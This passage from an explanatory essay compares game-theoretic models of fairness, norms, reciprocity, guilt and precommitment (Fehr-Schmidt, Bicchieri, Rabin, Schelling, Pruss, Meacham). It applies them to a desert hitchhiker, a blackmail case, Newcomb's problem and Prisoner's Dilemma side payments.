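Defecting against a cooperator reduces his payoff from 3 to 0, so the defector loses 3k from her payoff of 5 and gets 5 − 3k. She prefers to cooperate if 5 − 3k is less than 3, which means k is above 2/3. If k is above 2/3 for both players, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

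This looks like the earlier conditional honour cost with h = 3k, but in Bicchieri's model a person who is sensitive to a norm also dislikes being the victim of a breach, so a cooperator whose partner defects gets −3k instead of 0. This makes trust riskier. With k = 1, a player cooperates only if she thinks the probability that her partner will cooperate is above 0.8, compared with 0.5 under the honour cost alone with h = 3.

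Bicchieri says that a norm-follower in her example, which has payoffs of 4, 2, 1 and 0, will cooperate if they think the other player is more likely than not to be a norm-follower too. But her payoffs for k = 2 require a probability above 5/7. The threshold falls towards one half only as k becomes very large.

Bicchieri's rule subtracts more from the payoff when breaking the norm does more harm, so it also restricts how behavior can change with the stakes. If the norm is to pay a promised fare, keeping the fare costs the driver that amount, so the hitchhiker pays if k is above 1, whether the fare is 10 or 10,000. Over ten rides with different fares, a constant h allowed 11 patterns of payment, but a constant k allows only two, paying every fare or paying none (leaving aside the tie at k = 1). Paying small fares and keeping large ones is inconsistent with a constant k.

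The rule also connects the two problems. Anyone who pays the driver must have k above 1, so she will also cooperate with a player she is sure will cooperate, provided that a norm of cooperation applies there. The converse fails, because someone with k = 0.8 cooperates with that player but keeps the fare.

### Returning kindness and unkindness

Unlike those two rules, Matthew Rabin's rule in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993) considers why the other player acted as he did. It starts from the observation that people will give up money to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind, but are less willing to do either as the cost rises.

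To measure kindness, Rabin considers everything a player could have given the other, taking as fixed what she believes he will do. A fair amount is halfway between the most and the least she could give him, not counting wasteful options that leave one of them worse off and neither better off. Then:

- kindness = (what she gives him − the fair amount) ÷ (the most she could give − the least she could give, wasteful options included)
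- her utility = her material payoff + (his kindness to her) × (1 + her kindness to him)

His kindness here means how kind she believes he is being, which depends on what she thinks he expects her to do. The product grows, and she does better, when she responds to kindness with kindness or to unkindness with unkindness.

Baumann and Baumann (2025), in *Some Thoughts on Rabin Fairness*, work through the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against a cooperator, a player can give 3 by cooperating or 0 by defecting. The fair amount is 1.5, so cooperating has a kindness of 0.5 and defecting −0.5. If a dollar is worth χ units of utility and each player expects mutual cooperation, then:

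- cooperating = 3χ + 0.5 × 1.5 = 3χ + 0.75
- defecting = 5χ + 0.5 × 0.5 = 5χ + 0.25

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if χ is at most 0.25. At χ = 1, the 2 dollars a player gains from cheating outweigh the 0.5 she gains by returning kindness. Mutual defection is an equilibrium for every χ, because two players who expect it regard each other as unkind. Baumann and Baumann point out that the theory doesn't explain why two strangers would reach mutual cooperation rather than mutual defection.

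Rabin does not say how many dollars make a unit, and he describes his results for particular games as qualitative. A modeller who wants numerical predictions has to estimate χ, and can then predict what happens when the stakes grow. If every payoff is ten times as large, mutual cooperation requires χ to be at most 0.025, but the thresholds for β and k do not change.

Rabin illustrates the effect of stakes with farmers who leave vegetables on a roadside table beside a cash box that customers can't carry away. Most people will pay for corn when nobody is watching, but the farmers know that someone would take the cash if it were easy. Baumann and Baumann reply that if every buyer has the same χ, the theory predicts that they would all steal the box once it held enough money. Letting χ differ between people avoids this, as long as each buyer keeps the same χ at the next stall.

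Rabin's rule also differs from the first two when an experimenter forces the other player to cooperate. Rabin's player always defects in this case, because someone who had no choice has done her no kindness. Under inequity aversion, a player with β of at least 0.4 still cooperates, because the possible outcomes are the same. Bicchieri's formula also gives the same answer as before, unless the modeller specifies that the norm does not require cooperating with someone who was forced to cooperate.

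However, a player in Rabin's model can't be trusted to pay the hitchhiker's fare. Rabin describes two partners who can dissolve their business and take 5 each. If one instead leaves her money with the other, he can share, so that both get 6, or take all 12. Rabin finds it plausible that he would share, but the model predicts that he will take everything. If she expected him to share, she trusted him in order to earn more, so her trust doesn't count as kindness in the model. The same is true of a driver who expects a fare. Rabin suggests that one could add a wish to reward trust, but that would be another term in the rule, and it would have to apply to the business partners as well.

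### Why a table of payoffs is no longer enough

A standard payoff table has one utility per player for each combination of acts. Rabin shows that his rule cannot be written as such a table, using the example of a couple choosing between the opera and a boxing match. Both would rather go together than apart, but he prefers the opera and she prefers boxing. If both go to the opera, he gets a utility of 1 and she gets 0.5. If both go to boxing, he gets 0.5 and she gets 1. If they go to different events, each gets 0.

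Suppose he believes that she will go to the boxing. If he thinks she expects him to join her, he regards her choice as neither kind nor unkind. His utility is 0.5 from the boxing and 0 from the opera, so he goes to the boxing. If he thinks she expects him at the opera, he concludes that she is spoiling the evening for both of them. Her kindness is then −1, so his utility is −0.5 from the boxing and 0 from the opera, and he prefers the opera. He compares the same two acts in both cases, but his preference reverses, and no single pair of numbers can represent that.

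In a *psychological game*, utilities also depend on beliefs. In equilibrium, the players' beliefs have to match what everyone does. Baumann and Baumann note that beliefs can't just be treated as extra moves in an ordinary game, because a player could then choose her beliefs as well as her act.

The economists Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg apply this framework to guilt in *Guilt in Games* (2007). In their simplest version, a player feels guilty for giving someone less than that person expected, to the extent that she could have avoided it:

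- utility = own money − θ × (the other's disappointment that she could have prevented)

Suppose a player cooperates and believes his partner will too with probability q. He then expects 3q dollars. If she defects, he gets nothing, which is 3q less than he expected, so her utility is 5 − 3θq. She cooperates if θq is at least 2/3. If he is certain she will cooperate, q is 1 and the threshold for θ is 2/3, the same as for k. With θ = 1.5, she cooperates if she thinks q is at least 4/9. She has to guess q, so two equally conscientious players may behave differently because their guesses differ.

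Under this rule, a promise changes the payoffs by raising the driver's expectations, so the rule doesn't need a separate term for broken promises. If he is sure that the hitchhiker will pay, he is disappointed by 1,000 when she keeps the fare, so she pays if θ is at least 1. If she knows that he didn't believe her promise and drove her out of pity, she feels no guilt about keeping the money, whereas an honour penalty for breaking her word would still apply.

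Guilt of this kind is also less discriminating than conscience usually is. Suppose the other player intends to defect and is certain that she will cooperate, so he expects 5. If she defects too, he gets 1 and is disappointed by 4, so her utility is 1 − 4θ, compared with 0 if she cooperates. For θ above 1/4, she cooperates even though she knows he is cheating her, because he is counting on it. He feels no guilt, however large his own θ is, because she expects 0 and cheating her doesn't disappoint her. Both players' expectations are correct, so this is an equilibrium. The theory therefore allows lasting exploitation of people who are prone to guilt.

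### A place for the cost of breaking a rule

In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom divide a rule into five parts: the people it applies to; a "must", "must not" or "may"; the action; the conditions; and an "or else". "Players must cooperate when the other has cooperated, or else pay a fine" has all five. Without the "or else" it is a norm, and without the "must" as well it is only a shared strategy.

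The "must" allows an analyst to add *delta parameters*, which are gains or losses from obeying or breaking the prescription. Some come from within, such as pride or guilt, and some from other people, such as approval or a bad reputation. If obeying adds *a* to a player's payoff and breaking subtracts *b*, she cooperates with a cooperator when 3 + *a* is greater than 5 − *b*, that is, when *a* + *b* is greater than 2. The earlier honour cost *h* is the case where *a* = 0 and *b* = *h*.

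The modeller also has to choose between the two kinds of honour when writing out the conditions. The rule "players must cooperate" penalizes every defection, while "players must cooperate when the other has cooperated" penalizes only defection against a player who has cooperated.

Crawford and Ostrom allow a delta only if people in the group share a prescription, which excludes a private distaste for picking up the second box in Newcomb's problem. If the delta comes from other people's reactions, those people need some way to find out what the player did. An "or else" also needs a further norm or rule that authorises someone to impose the penalty, and another that gives someone the task of monitoring.

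Bicchieri and Sontuoso's *Game-theoretic accounts of norms* describes George Akerlof's 1980 model, in which the delta from other people is a loss of reputation. A norm forbids employers to hire workers at a reduced wage. Existing employees won't train newcomers who accept less, because helping to break the norm would make others think less of them. An analyst can check whether the workers know about the norm and whether they would find out who had trained the newcomers.

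But the grammar does not determine how large a delta is or how it changes with the stakes. Two analysts could agree on the prescription and still assign it deltas of 2 and 2,000. Other economists fill this gap by scoring each outcome by how appropriate people think it is. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's *A Theory of Injunctive Norms* describes such models, in which people weigh what they want to do against what they ought to do under shared norms.

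### Which properties matter, and where

Dietrich and List, who defended preferences as real mental states, have also given a general account of how preferences depend on the situation. Their model in *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence* (2016) has two parts. One specifies which properties motivate the agent in each context. The other ranks bundles of properties, and this ranking stays the same across contexts. To predict a choice, the modeller lists the motivating properties each option has and looks up which bundle ranks higher.

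Suppose an agent ranks "3 dollars, honestly" above "5 dollars, by deception". She must then choose the 3 dollars whenever both money and honesty motivate her. At a poker table, deception may not trouble her. If only money motivates her there, she takes the 5 dollars, even though her ranking has not changed.

Context can affect choice by changing the properties of the options or by changing which properties motivate the chooser. Sen's polite guest always cares about not taking the last apple, but whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is in the basket, so her choices can change while her concern stays the same. The poker player may have the same options elsewhere, in terms of money and deception, but different properties motivate her when she plays poker.

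The earlier rules fit this scheme. Under inequity aversion, a player's own money and the gap between the players matter in every context, while in Bicchieri's rule, harm from a breach matters only where a norm applies. A modeller can use either rule to predict a choice in a new context, but to use Bicchieri's she must first know whether the norm applies there. If she could change the motivating properties whenever a prediction failed, she could again split outcomes at will.

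### Cooperating with a partner and refusing a blackmailer

Sympathy could make Twinky stay silent, but it also made Donald more willing to pay Stormy. A rule of returning kindness for kindness and harm for harm might do better, and we can check this with Rabin's formulas.

Treat Donald's choice as a plan to pay or refuse, made at the same time as Stormy decides whether to demand the 10. If she expects him to pay, demanding leaves him with −10 when she could have left him with 0, so her kindness is −0.5. Paying is neutral towards her, because refusing would hurt them both. Refusing has a kindness of −1. His utilities are:

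- paying = −10χ − 0.5
- refusing = −100χ

He refuses if 90χ is less than 0.5, that is, if χ is below 1/180. If χ = 0.005, a dollar is worth 0.005 units, and Donald refuses Stormy and also cooperates in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game with a partner he expects to cooperate. In each case he will give up to about 100 dollars to answer the other person in kind. The same value of χ explains both acts and predicts that he would pay Stormy if refusing cost him 150 dollars more than paying.

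Rabin found the same pattern in Chicken, where a player facing an opponent who won't back down may also refuse to back down if the stakes are small enough. His model covers only two-player games in which the players know each other's payoffs and move without seeing each other's choice. Blackmail is played in sequence, and Rabin considered extending the model to sequential games essential for applied work.

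Inequity aversion can also make Donald refuse, though for a different reason. Suppose exposure would cost Stormy 100 as well. Refusing leaves them equal at −100, while paying leaves Donald 20 behind, giving him a utility of −10 − 20α. He refuses if α is above 4.5. With α = 5, he would also turn down ultimatum offers below about 45 per cent. If his β were 0.6, he would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma only when at least 96 per cent sure of his partner. If exposure would cost Stormy 80 or less, he would pay however large α was, since refusing would leave him at least as far behind as paying.

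Bicchieri's rule does not lead Donald to refuse. If Stormy's demand breaks a norm, he loses 10 from the breach when he pays and 100 when he refuses, so a higher k makes refusing look worse. Adding a norm against paying blackmailers doesn't help either, because the rule lowers Donald's payoff only for losses he causes another player, and his payment makes Stormy richer. The modeller would have to include later victims as players and show that his payment harms them. Guilt also gives him a reason to pay, because Stormy expects the money.

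| Rule | Cooperates with a cooperator | Pays the driver | Refuses Stormy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | β at least 0.4 | β at least 0.5 if the rescue counts as a gain, otherwise never | α above 4.5 |
| Norm-based utility | k above 2/3 | k above 1 | Never |
| Reciprocity | χ at most 0.25 | Never | χ below 1/180 |
| Guilt aversion | θ at least 2/3 | θ at least 1 | Never |

The table assumes that exposure would lower Stormy's payoff by 100 and that the cooperator and the driver fully expect the player to do her part. None of the rules gives anyone a reason to leave the second box in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has no stated payoff.

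A prediction of "never" counts in a rule's favour as much as against it, because it shows what evidence would refute the rule. If the same people pay drivers, cooperate with partners and refuse blackmailers, reciprocity needs at least one more term to explain their behaviour. Inequity aversion could explain all three choices with two parameters, but it would then imply that those people are very reluctant to trust anyone.

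Bicchieri suggests another way to separate motives, which is to tell a player that the other will move next and must do the opposite of what she does. She then has to be either the cheat or the victim. A benevolent person should prefer to be the victim if the cost is not too great, while someone who only follows a norm of cooperation sees no reason to. The test works less well for people with moderate sympathy. A player who gives the other's dollars a weight between 2/3 and 1 cooperates with a cooperator, but would still choose to be the cheat here.

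### Who decides which norm applies

A modeller who holds k constant can still change the norm, by saying that a norm of cooperation was active wherever people cooperated and inactive wherever they defected. Bicchieri does think people follow norms only when something in the situation draws their attention to them, and that several norms may apply at once. She admits that this claim "risks being hopelessly vague (and untestable)" without a theory of what makes a norm stand out.

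Her definition provides some protection. People follow a social norm because they know the rule applies to this kind of situation, expect enough others to follow it, and believe that enough others expect them to follow it and will perhaps penalise them if they don't. They would not want to follow it without those expectations. An investigator can ask people about their expectations separately from observing what they do, or change the expectations and see whether behaviour changes too. If people share money without these expectations, the norm does not explain their sharing.

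The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) notes that in models such as Rabin's, the theorist defines fairness or kindness once, for everyone. This leaves little room for adjustment, even though what people consider fair varies between cultures and situations. A single standard will therefore sometimes be wrong about the players, but using a different standard for each group requires evidence of what that group believes. According to the entry, no one has yet fully formalised, in a model that applies to any game, how people's expectations about behaviour work together with their expectations about what others approve of.

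Inequity aversion requires a similar choice about whom people compare themselves with and what they count. Fehr and Schmidt call this an empirical question. They assume that in the laboratory, where strangers enter as equals and receive their roles at random, people compare themselves with the other players and take equal shares as the standard. In the desert, whether the hitchhiker could ever have a reason to pay depended on whether the rescue counted as a gain.

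The players may also interpret the rules in whatever way benefits them most, as Bicchieri notes people tend to do with ambiguous cues. The hitchhiker could think that people should pay what they promised, or that nobody should charge for saving a life. Under the second norm, she keeps the fare however large her k is. A modeller who waits to see what the hitchhiker does can always find a norm that fits. The modeller should instead ask other travellers and drivers beforehand which norm they would expect the hitchhiker to follow. If they disagree, the prediction has to include that uncertainty.

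## Make the commitment a move in the game

Fairness, norms and guilt can make the hitchhiker pay only if she already cares about them. A modeller could instead leave her selfish and let her do something in the desert that would make her worse off if she later kept the fare. The penalty then comes from an act within the story, which she will choose only if it is available and leaves her better off overall.

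### A bond for the hitchhiker

Suppose the driver can't read faces. The trip costs him 200 and the fare is still 1,000, so if he thinks the hitchhiker will pay with probability q, he expects to gain 1,000q − 200. He drives only if q is above 0.2. Before he decides, she can phone a bonding company and post a bond of 1,500 for a fee of 50. The company returns the bond if she pays the fare and keeps it otherwise.

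Game theorists solve a game like this by *backward induction*, which means working out the last choice first and using the result to work out the earlier ones:

1. In the city, a hitchhiker with a bond loses 1,000 if she pays and 1,500 if she doesn't, so she pays. Without a bond, she loses 1,000 if she pays and nothing if she doesn't, so she keeps the fare.
2. The driver foresees this. He expects to gain 800 by driving someone with a bond and to lose 200 by driving someone without one, so he drives only if he sees a bond.
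3. In the desert, posting the bond leaves her alive and 1,050 poorer. Not posting it means dying, which is as bad for her as losing 1,000,000. She posts the bond.

She follows causal decision theory (CDT) throughout and cares only about money and survival. The arithmetic of her choice in the city is the same as with an honour cost of 1,500, and any bond above 1,000 would work. It looks suspicious when a modeller chooses the number to get the wanted answer, but a sensible hitchhiker would choose her bond that way.

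The bond also has consequences that a modeller can check. The hitchhiker would pay a fee of up to 999,000 for it. If the company accepted bonds of at most 900, she would be 100 better off forfeiting the bond than paying the driver, so he would leave her behind. He would also leave her if he could not check whether she had posted a bond. His decision could not then depend on the bond, so posting one would only cost her money. She would therefore not post one, and the driver, expecting this, would leave her to die.

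### What the model must now state

The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining around moves like this. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, which the seller knows. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away, and the seller does best to accept $16,000. Because of the bet, the buyer is telling the truth when he says he won't pay more.

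Schelling admits that the example is artificial. Whether a buyer can find such a device depends on who he is, where he lives and whether courts enforce bets. In *Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) calls commitment "mainly an empirical and institutional" topic. A modeller who includes commitment as a move therefore has to answer several factual questions that he could skip by using an honour cost.

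Some players can make binding promises and others can't. A company can commit to repaying a loan because it has the right to be sued, and nobody would lend to it otherwise. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who wants to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him. They may find no way to make that promise binding, however desperately they search. A modeller who gave the prisoner a large payoff penalty for breaking her word would free her by assumption. Being unable to commit can also protect people. A voter who must vote in secret can't prove how she voted, so there is no point in bribing or threatening her.

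The outcome depends on when each player commits. If the seller announces a binding price of $19,000 before the buyer makes his bet, the seller gets the better deal. If they commit at the same time, without knowing what the other is doing, neither can back down and there is no sale. In the blackmail problem, Donald has to commit to refusing before Stormy commits to exposing him. If he commits afterwards, he only makes sure that she carries out her threat.

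The buyer could also make his claim true by moving his business away from the house, so that the house really was worth only $16,000 to him. But then he would be no better off than if he had paid the full price.

Schelling points out that communicating a commitment takes evidence as well as words. You can prove you have a loaded gun by showing it, but not by saying you have one. The act that triggers the penalty has to be visible too. Someone who buys a vote in a secret election can't observe the vote, so he may have to make payment depend on the candidate winning. Similarly, the bonding company needs proof that the hitchhiker paid. If it accepts only a receipt signed by the driver, the driver can demand almost 1,500 for his signature.

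**Can anyone undo it?** The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the buyer's bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if he refuses. The third party would get nothing from that sale, so he has reason to accept. The hitchhiker could try the same once she reaches the city. She could tell the company that unless it returns her bond for 500, she will pay the driver and the company will get nothing. If it agrees, she loses 500 instead of 1,000, the company gains 500, and the driver gets nothing. A driver who expects this won't give her a lift. Schelling suggests that firms might specialise in holding such contracts, but would succeed only if they were known never to renegotiate.

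### A penalty in the payoff table

Under Schelling's general definition, a player makes a commitment, threat or promise by visibly and irreversibly reducing selected payoffs of her own. In his example, Column moves first, and Row moves after seeing Column's choice. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column chooses I | Column chooses II |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses i | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Row chooses ii | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

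Row would answer I with i, and II with ii. Column therefore chooses I, which gives him 5 instead of 2, and Row gets 2. If, before Column moves, Row attaches a penalty of 5 to choosing i, her payoffs from i fall to −3 and −4, so she will choose ii whatever he does. Column would then get 1 from I or 2 from II, so he chooses II, and Row gets 5 without incurring the penalty.

Row has gained 3 and Column has lost 3, so players do not always lower their own payoffs in order to cooperate. The hitchhiker's bond helps the driver because it backs a promise that he wants her to keep. The house buyer's bet works the same way but only takes money from the seller.

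Schelling then puts the commitment into a single table. Row has three opening moves (a penalty on i, a penalty on ii, or neither) and four ways of responding to Column, which makes twelve strategies. Column has eight, because he chooses between I and II for each of Row's three opening moves. The table has the same solution as before. But Schelling warns that nobody can learn about commitment by studying games already in this form, because it hides the order of moves, the communication and the means of enforcement. Subtracting an honour cost directly from the payoffs hides them in the same way.

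### Agents who can only lower their utility

Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, offers a model without third parties. He imagines agents who can lower their own utility in any scenario they choose, by any amount, but can never raise it. An agent might lower her utility by making a promise, or by building a robot that will give her a painful shock in certain circumstances.

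Pruss's model has no bonus for keeping a promise. If it did, people would have a reason to promise to do things they were going to do anyway, such as eating breakfast, to collect the bonus. Crawford and Ostrom allowed for rewards as well as penalties, but Pruss's argument shows why only penalties make sense when agents can create these terms for themselves.

His main application is blackmail. Once Stormy has made her demand, Donald loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing. Suppose that beforehand he had lowered the utility of paying by c:

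- utility of paying = −10 − c
- utility of refusing = −100

Donald refuses if c is above 90. If Stormy can predict this, she makes no demand, and he loses nothing. Schwarz's proud Donald needed a loss of the same size, but Schwarz supplied it as the designer. Here Donald has a reason to impose it on himself.

Pruss explains why Donald doesn't just adopt a policy of refusing. Donald could drop a policy freely, and once the demand had arrived he would do better to drop it. The penalty is harder to escape. Suppose c is 95, so paying has a utility of −105, and Stormy makes her demand anyway, by mistake. Donald would like to restore the utility of paying to −10, but he can't raise it. He could make himself pay by lowering the utility of refusing below −105, but that would leave him with −105, so he refuses and gets −100.

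The same power would get the hitchhiker home, because she would use it to lower the utility of keeping the fare by more than 1,000. Pruss adds that such an agent would penalise herself for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, though under CDT she has a reason to do so only before the predictor acts. That reason is a better basis for the penalty than the strange distaste for the second box that a modeller would otherwise have to attribute to her. Requiring such a reason also rules out some penalties. The hitchhiker has no reason to give herself a horror of looking easy to exploit, since it would stop her paying and leave her in the desert.

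This depends on the power working in only one direction, and Pruss calls the model simplistic. People get over broken promises, and someone who can build the robot can probably switch it off. A reader of his post suggested that guilt and other people's disapproval already give us some of this power. Pruss replied that he meant that failing to keep a commitment is in itself a way of being worse off, regardless of how anyone feels about it.

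### Causal decision theory with precommitment

A defender of CDT might argue that nobody needs functional decision theory (FDT) if agents can bind themselves. The hitchhiker could keep following CDT and precommit whenever doing so benefits her. But an intention to pay isn't enough, because she would still face the same choice in the city. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) makes this point more precisely by distinguishing two possible meanings of "binding".

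Binding might mean having more willpower, so that an agent always carries out her plans. Meacham shows that this gives a follower of the standard theory no advantage, because she either plans what the theory recommends and ends up where she would have anyway, or carries out a different plan and is no longer following the theory. Binding can also mean having extra options, each of which takes the agent straight to the result of following some plan. Only this kind helps her, and the bond is a real-life approximation to it.

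Even then, a follower of CDT binds herself only if doing so causes something good. Suppose the police have already separated Twinky from her clone, and Twinky can sign a contract, without her clone knowing, that imposes a penalty large enough to stop her from confessing. If she signs, she will serve 1 year instead of 0 if her clone stays silent, and 10 instead of 5 if her clone confesses. So she doesn't sign, and neither does her clone. Making herself unable to confess before she was cloned would have helped, if she could have done it, because her clone would have been unable to confess too.

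Newcomb's problem has the same difficulty with timing. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, an agent who binds herself to taking one only loses 1,000 by doing so. Meacham considers a predictor who fills the boxes before the agent is born. Nothing she does could come early enough to affect the prediction, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes and gets 1,000. A follower of FDT still takes one. CDT with precommitment can therefore match FDT's results only where the agent has a chance to act before the other side decides. The hitchhiker usually has that chance, and so does someone a blackmailer hasn't yet chosen as a victim.

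### Is it an excuse that the agent could not bind herself?

Defenders of the standard theory could accept that some agents have no chance to bind themselves but deny that this counts against the theory. Meacham finds this view in a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, and calls it the *Binding Principle*. According to this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

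Their example is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking any one piece makes her better off whatever she does about the rest, because one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite number. So she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when refusing every piece would have left her with 0. If she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred, she would have nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

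Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different decision problem. Doing well in that problem, he argues, doesn't excuse doing badly in the original. He compares this defence to answering a complaint about someone's situation by saying that she would be fine in another. Critics of the honour cost likewise complained that it replaced the original problem with an easier one. Making precommitment a move explains where the cost comes from, but it doesn't help an agent who can't precommit.

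Even if we accepted the Binding Principle, it would not answer every complaint against CDT. It would excuse the theory in Satan's Apple and in cases where a follower of CDT keeps changing her mind, but Meacham finds that it doesn't answer the complaint that followers of CDT end up poor in Newcomb's problem. CDT's main rival among standard theories is *evidential decision theory*, which evaluates an act by what it indicates about the outcome. An evidential agent takes one box when box B is opaque, because doing so is a sign that it contains the million. When both boxes are transparent, she takes both and usually finds the million missing. If she can bind herself before looking, she binds herself to one box and becomes rich. The principle would therefore excuse her poverty in the transparent version, but not the poverty of a causal agent whose choice was predicted before she was born, because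 the causal agent stays poor even when she can bind herself.

Meacham accepts a weaker claim, that nobody should blame a decision rule for a result that no rule could avoid without precommitment. But some rules can avoid the results at issue here without it.

### Acting as one would have bound oneself

One of them is Meacham's own *cohesive decision theory*, which tells an agent to do now what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. A plan, for this purpose, specifies an act for every decision she might face. She gives each plan a value:

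- value of a plan = the sum, over all possible worlds, of (her initial probability for that world if she follows the plan) × (her initial utility for that world)

She then finds the plan with the highest value and does what it prescribes for her present situation. What she has learned since still matters, because a plan can prescribe different acts for different information. For the hitchhiker, a plan to pay on arrival has a much higher value than a plan to keep the fare, so she pays. She doesn't need to post a bond or to have thought about drivers before meeting one.

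Meacham offers the rule mainly as a counterexample, to show that agents who can't bind themselves don't have to do badly, and he acknowledges that it has counterintuitive results. Its evidential version tells the agent to leave the 1,000 behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, when she can see the million. It also tells an alcoholic to go to a bar that she likes for its atmosphere, though she expects to start drinking if she goes. The rule evaluates each plan on the assumption that she follows it, so the best plan is to go and not drink. It is also unclear what should count as an agent's "initial" probabilities. Her first beliefs as an infant seem an arbitrary choice, so Meacham prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence.

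A causal version seems to share the earlier problem with timing. If the predictor filled the boxes before the agent was born, no plan of hers can affect their contents, so the plan to take both still has the higher causal value.

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed *resolute choice* in 1990, the view that it can be rational to carry out a plan even when doing so has become the worse option. Meacham notes that McClennen's theory and Gauthier's, unlike cohesive decision theory, require the agent to have made the plan or commitment earlier. If Eve planned to stop after a hundred pieces, McClennen's theory requires her to stop, while Meacham's only permits it. A resolute hitchhiker who decided in the desert to pay will pay. If she was unconscious when the driver found her and so never decided to pay, resolute choice gives her no reason to, but the cohesive rule could still require it.

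Both proposals leave the payoffs unchanged and change what counts as a rational choice in the city, so neither is a form of precommitment. Someone who thinks a rational agent always does what is best from the moment of choice onward will object to both for the same reason he objects to FDT.

### Commitment theory

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* tries to avoid that objection by separating decision theory, the study of which choices are rational, from commitment theory, the study of how we should force our future selves to be irrational. Its author, Schmied, thinks that defenders of CDT could then accept nearly everything FDT recommends without calling it rational to pay the driver or take the box with the bomb. They would only have to agree that it is good to become someone who does these things.

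Earlier, his generalized precommitment, made on the count of three, looked like a mere intention. He answers that brains are physical systems and that thinking can change what they do later, as when someone tells herself at night to get up early and then does. He describes the change as a lasting attachment to acting correctly, and calls it an empirical question whether anyone could keep to it when her life was at stake. If the attachment makes betraying one's past self painful, it is a penalty of the kind Pruss describes. It works only as far as people can produce it in themselves, and many people who tell themselves to get up early fail to do so.

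Schmied also addresses the timing problem. He thinks it hardly arises for humans, because nobody has been predicting them in enough detail to tell, before they made the commitment, whether they would make it. That seems right for drivers and blackmailers. It doesn't solve the problem for the agent in Meacham's example, though such an agent may not exist.

Schmied regards Meacham's theory as the closest academic relative of FDT, but finds it less attractive than his own proposal because it implies that burning to death is rational. One reader objected that if "rational" means what we should do, Schmied gives up the most important word in the argument by telling us to make ourselves irrational. Another took the familiar view that a rational procedure need not produce the rational act, and compared this to the conflict in ethics between judging acts and judging rules. Schmied disagreed with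 that too. He thinks FDT's defenders are right that the act itself is correct but haven't explained why, and he doubts that anyone can without metaphysics. He offers commitment theory as a way for people to agree on what to do while still disagreeing about why.

### When the players set the payoffs themselves

The hitchhiker changed only her own payoffs. In many situations each side can also offer to change the other's, for instance by promising to pay for cooperation. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 dollars, each player makes a binding offer to pay the other 2 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each gets 3. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 but has to pay 2, which also leaves 3. A player facing a defector gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore never worse than defection and sometimes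 better, even for players who care only about money.

In *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) proved that players who can make binding offers don't always reach an *efficient* result, here meaning one with the largest possible total payoff. In the games they studied, players first make binding offers of payments that depend on what everyone does, and then play. The outcome is sometimes inefficient even when everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing.

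The same Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can happen. Suppose the man has offered 2 for cooperation, and the woman replaces her own offer with a more elaborate one. She will return whatever he pays her, and she will pay him 1.10 if he cooperates while she defects. After these payments, the game is as follows, with her payoff first:

| | He cooperates | He defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
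| She defects | 3.90, 1.10 | 1, 1 |

She now does better by defecting, whatever he does. He knows this, so he cooperates, which gives him 1.10 rather than the 1 he would get by defecting. She has paid him to let her exploit him, and she gets 3.90 instead of the 3 she would get from mutual cooperation, but their total falls from 6 to 5.

Any other set of fixed offers that leads to mutual cooperation has the same problem. Mutual cooperation yields 6 dollars to share, so at least one player gets 3 or less and can switch to an offer like the woman's. The simple offers worked only because they depended on the other player's act alone. A modeller who says that the players will "contract their way" to cooperation therefore has to specify which contracts they can write. The order of offers also matters, as *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players achieve more of a certain type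 of efficiency when they take turns making offers than when they make them simultaneously.

Experimenters have tested simple offers of this kind. In *Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, James Andreoni and Hal Varian (1999) let each player offer to pay the other for cooperating. Cooperation became more common, though many players still defected. Players' tastes for cooperation and equality seemed to affect how they responded to the payments. In *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Gary Charness, Guillaume Fréchette and Cheng-Zhong Qin (2007) also had players choose binding payments before they played. These players cooperated much more often than players who could not make payments. They cooperated most often when the two payments were large enough and exactly equal, which we would not expect if players cared only about their own money.

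*Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* reports an experiment on a different game, in which a proposer can offer a responder money to avoid a costly conflict. If both care only about money, theory predicts that binding offers will prevent conflict on terms that strongly favour the proposer. If offers aren't binding, proposers should offer nothing and conflict should always follow. Binding offers did reduce conflict in the experiment, but 30 per cent of responders rejected them, and proposers offered more equal terms than the theory predicted. A dislike of unequal results could explain both findings. Alternatively, responders may have overestimated their chances in the conflict, and proposers may have expected them to. We can't tell which explanation is right from the rejections alone.

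## Explain why an agent would carry the cost

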